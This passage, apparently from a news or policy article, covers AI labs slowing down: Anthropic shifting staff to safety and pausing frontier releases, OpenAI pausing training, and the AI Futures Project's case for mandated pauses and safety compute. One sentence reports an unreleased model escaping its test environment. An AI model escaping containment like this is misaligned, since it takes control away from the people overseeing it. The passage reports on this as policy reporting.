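Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. OpenAI's restraint has been temporary too. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported in August that the company was pausing frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment.

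The AI Futures Project believes the US government would need almost no preparation to require American companies to pause. If so, the main obstacle to a short slowdown is political. A longer one would need China's cooperation, as well as inspections that neither country is ready to carry out. The group therefore recommends testing the rules now, beginning with a requirement to use 5 to 20% of computing power for published safety research. Its members disagree about whether to slow down sharply today, but all of them would do so once companies could fully automate software engineering. Their median forecasts for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030.
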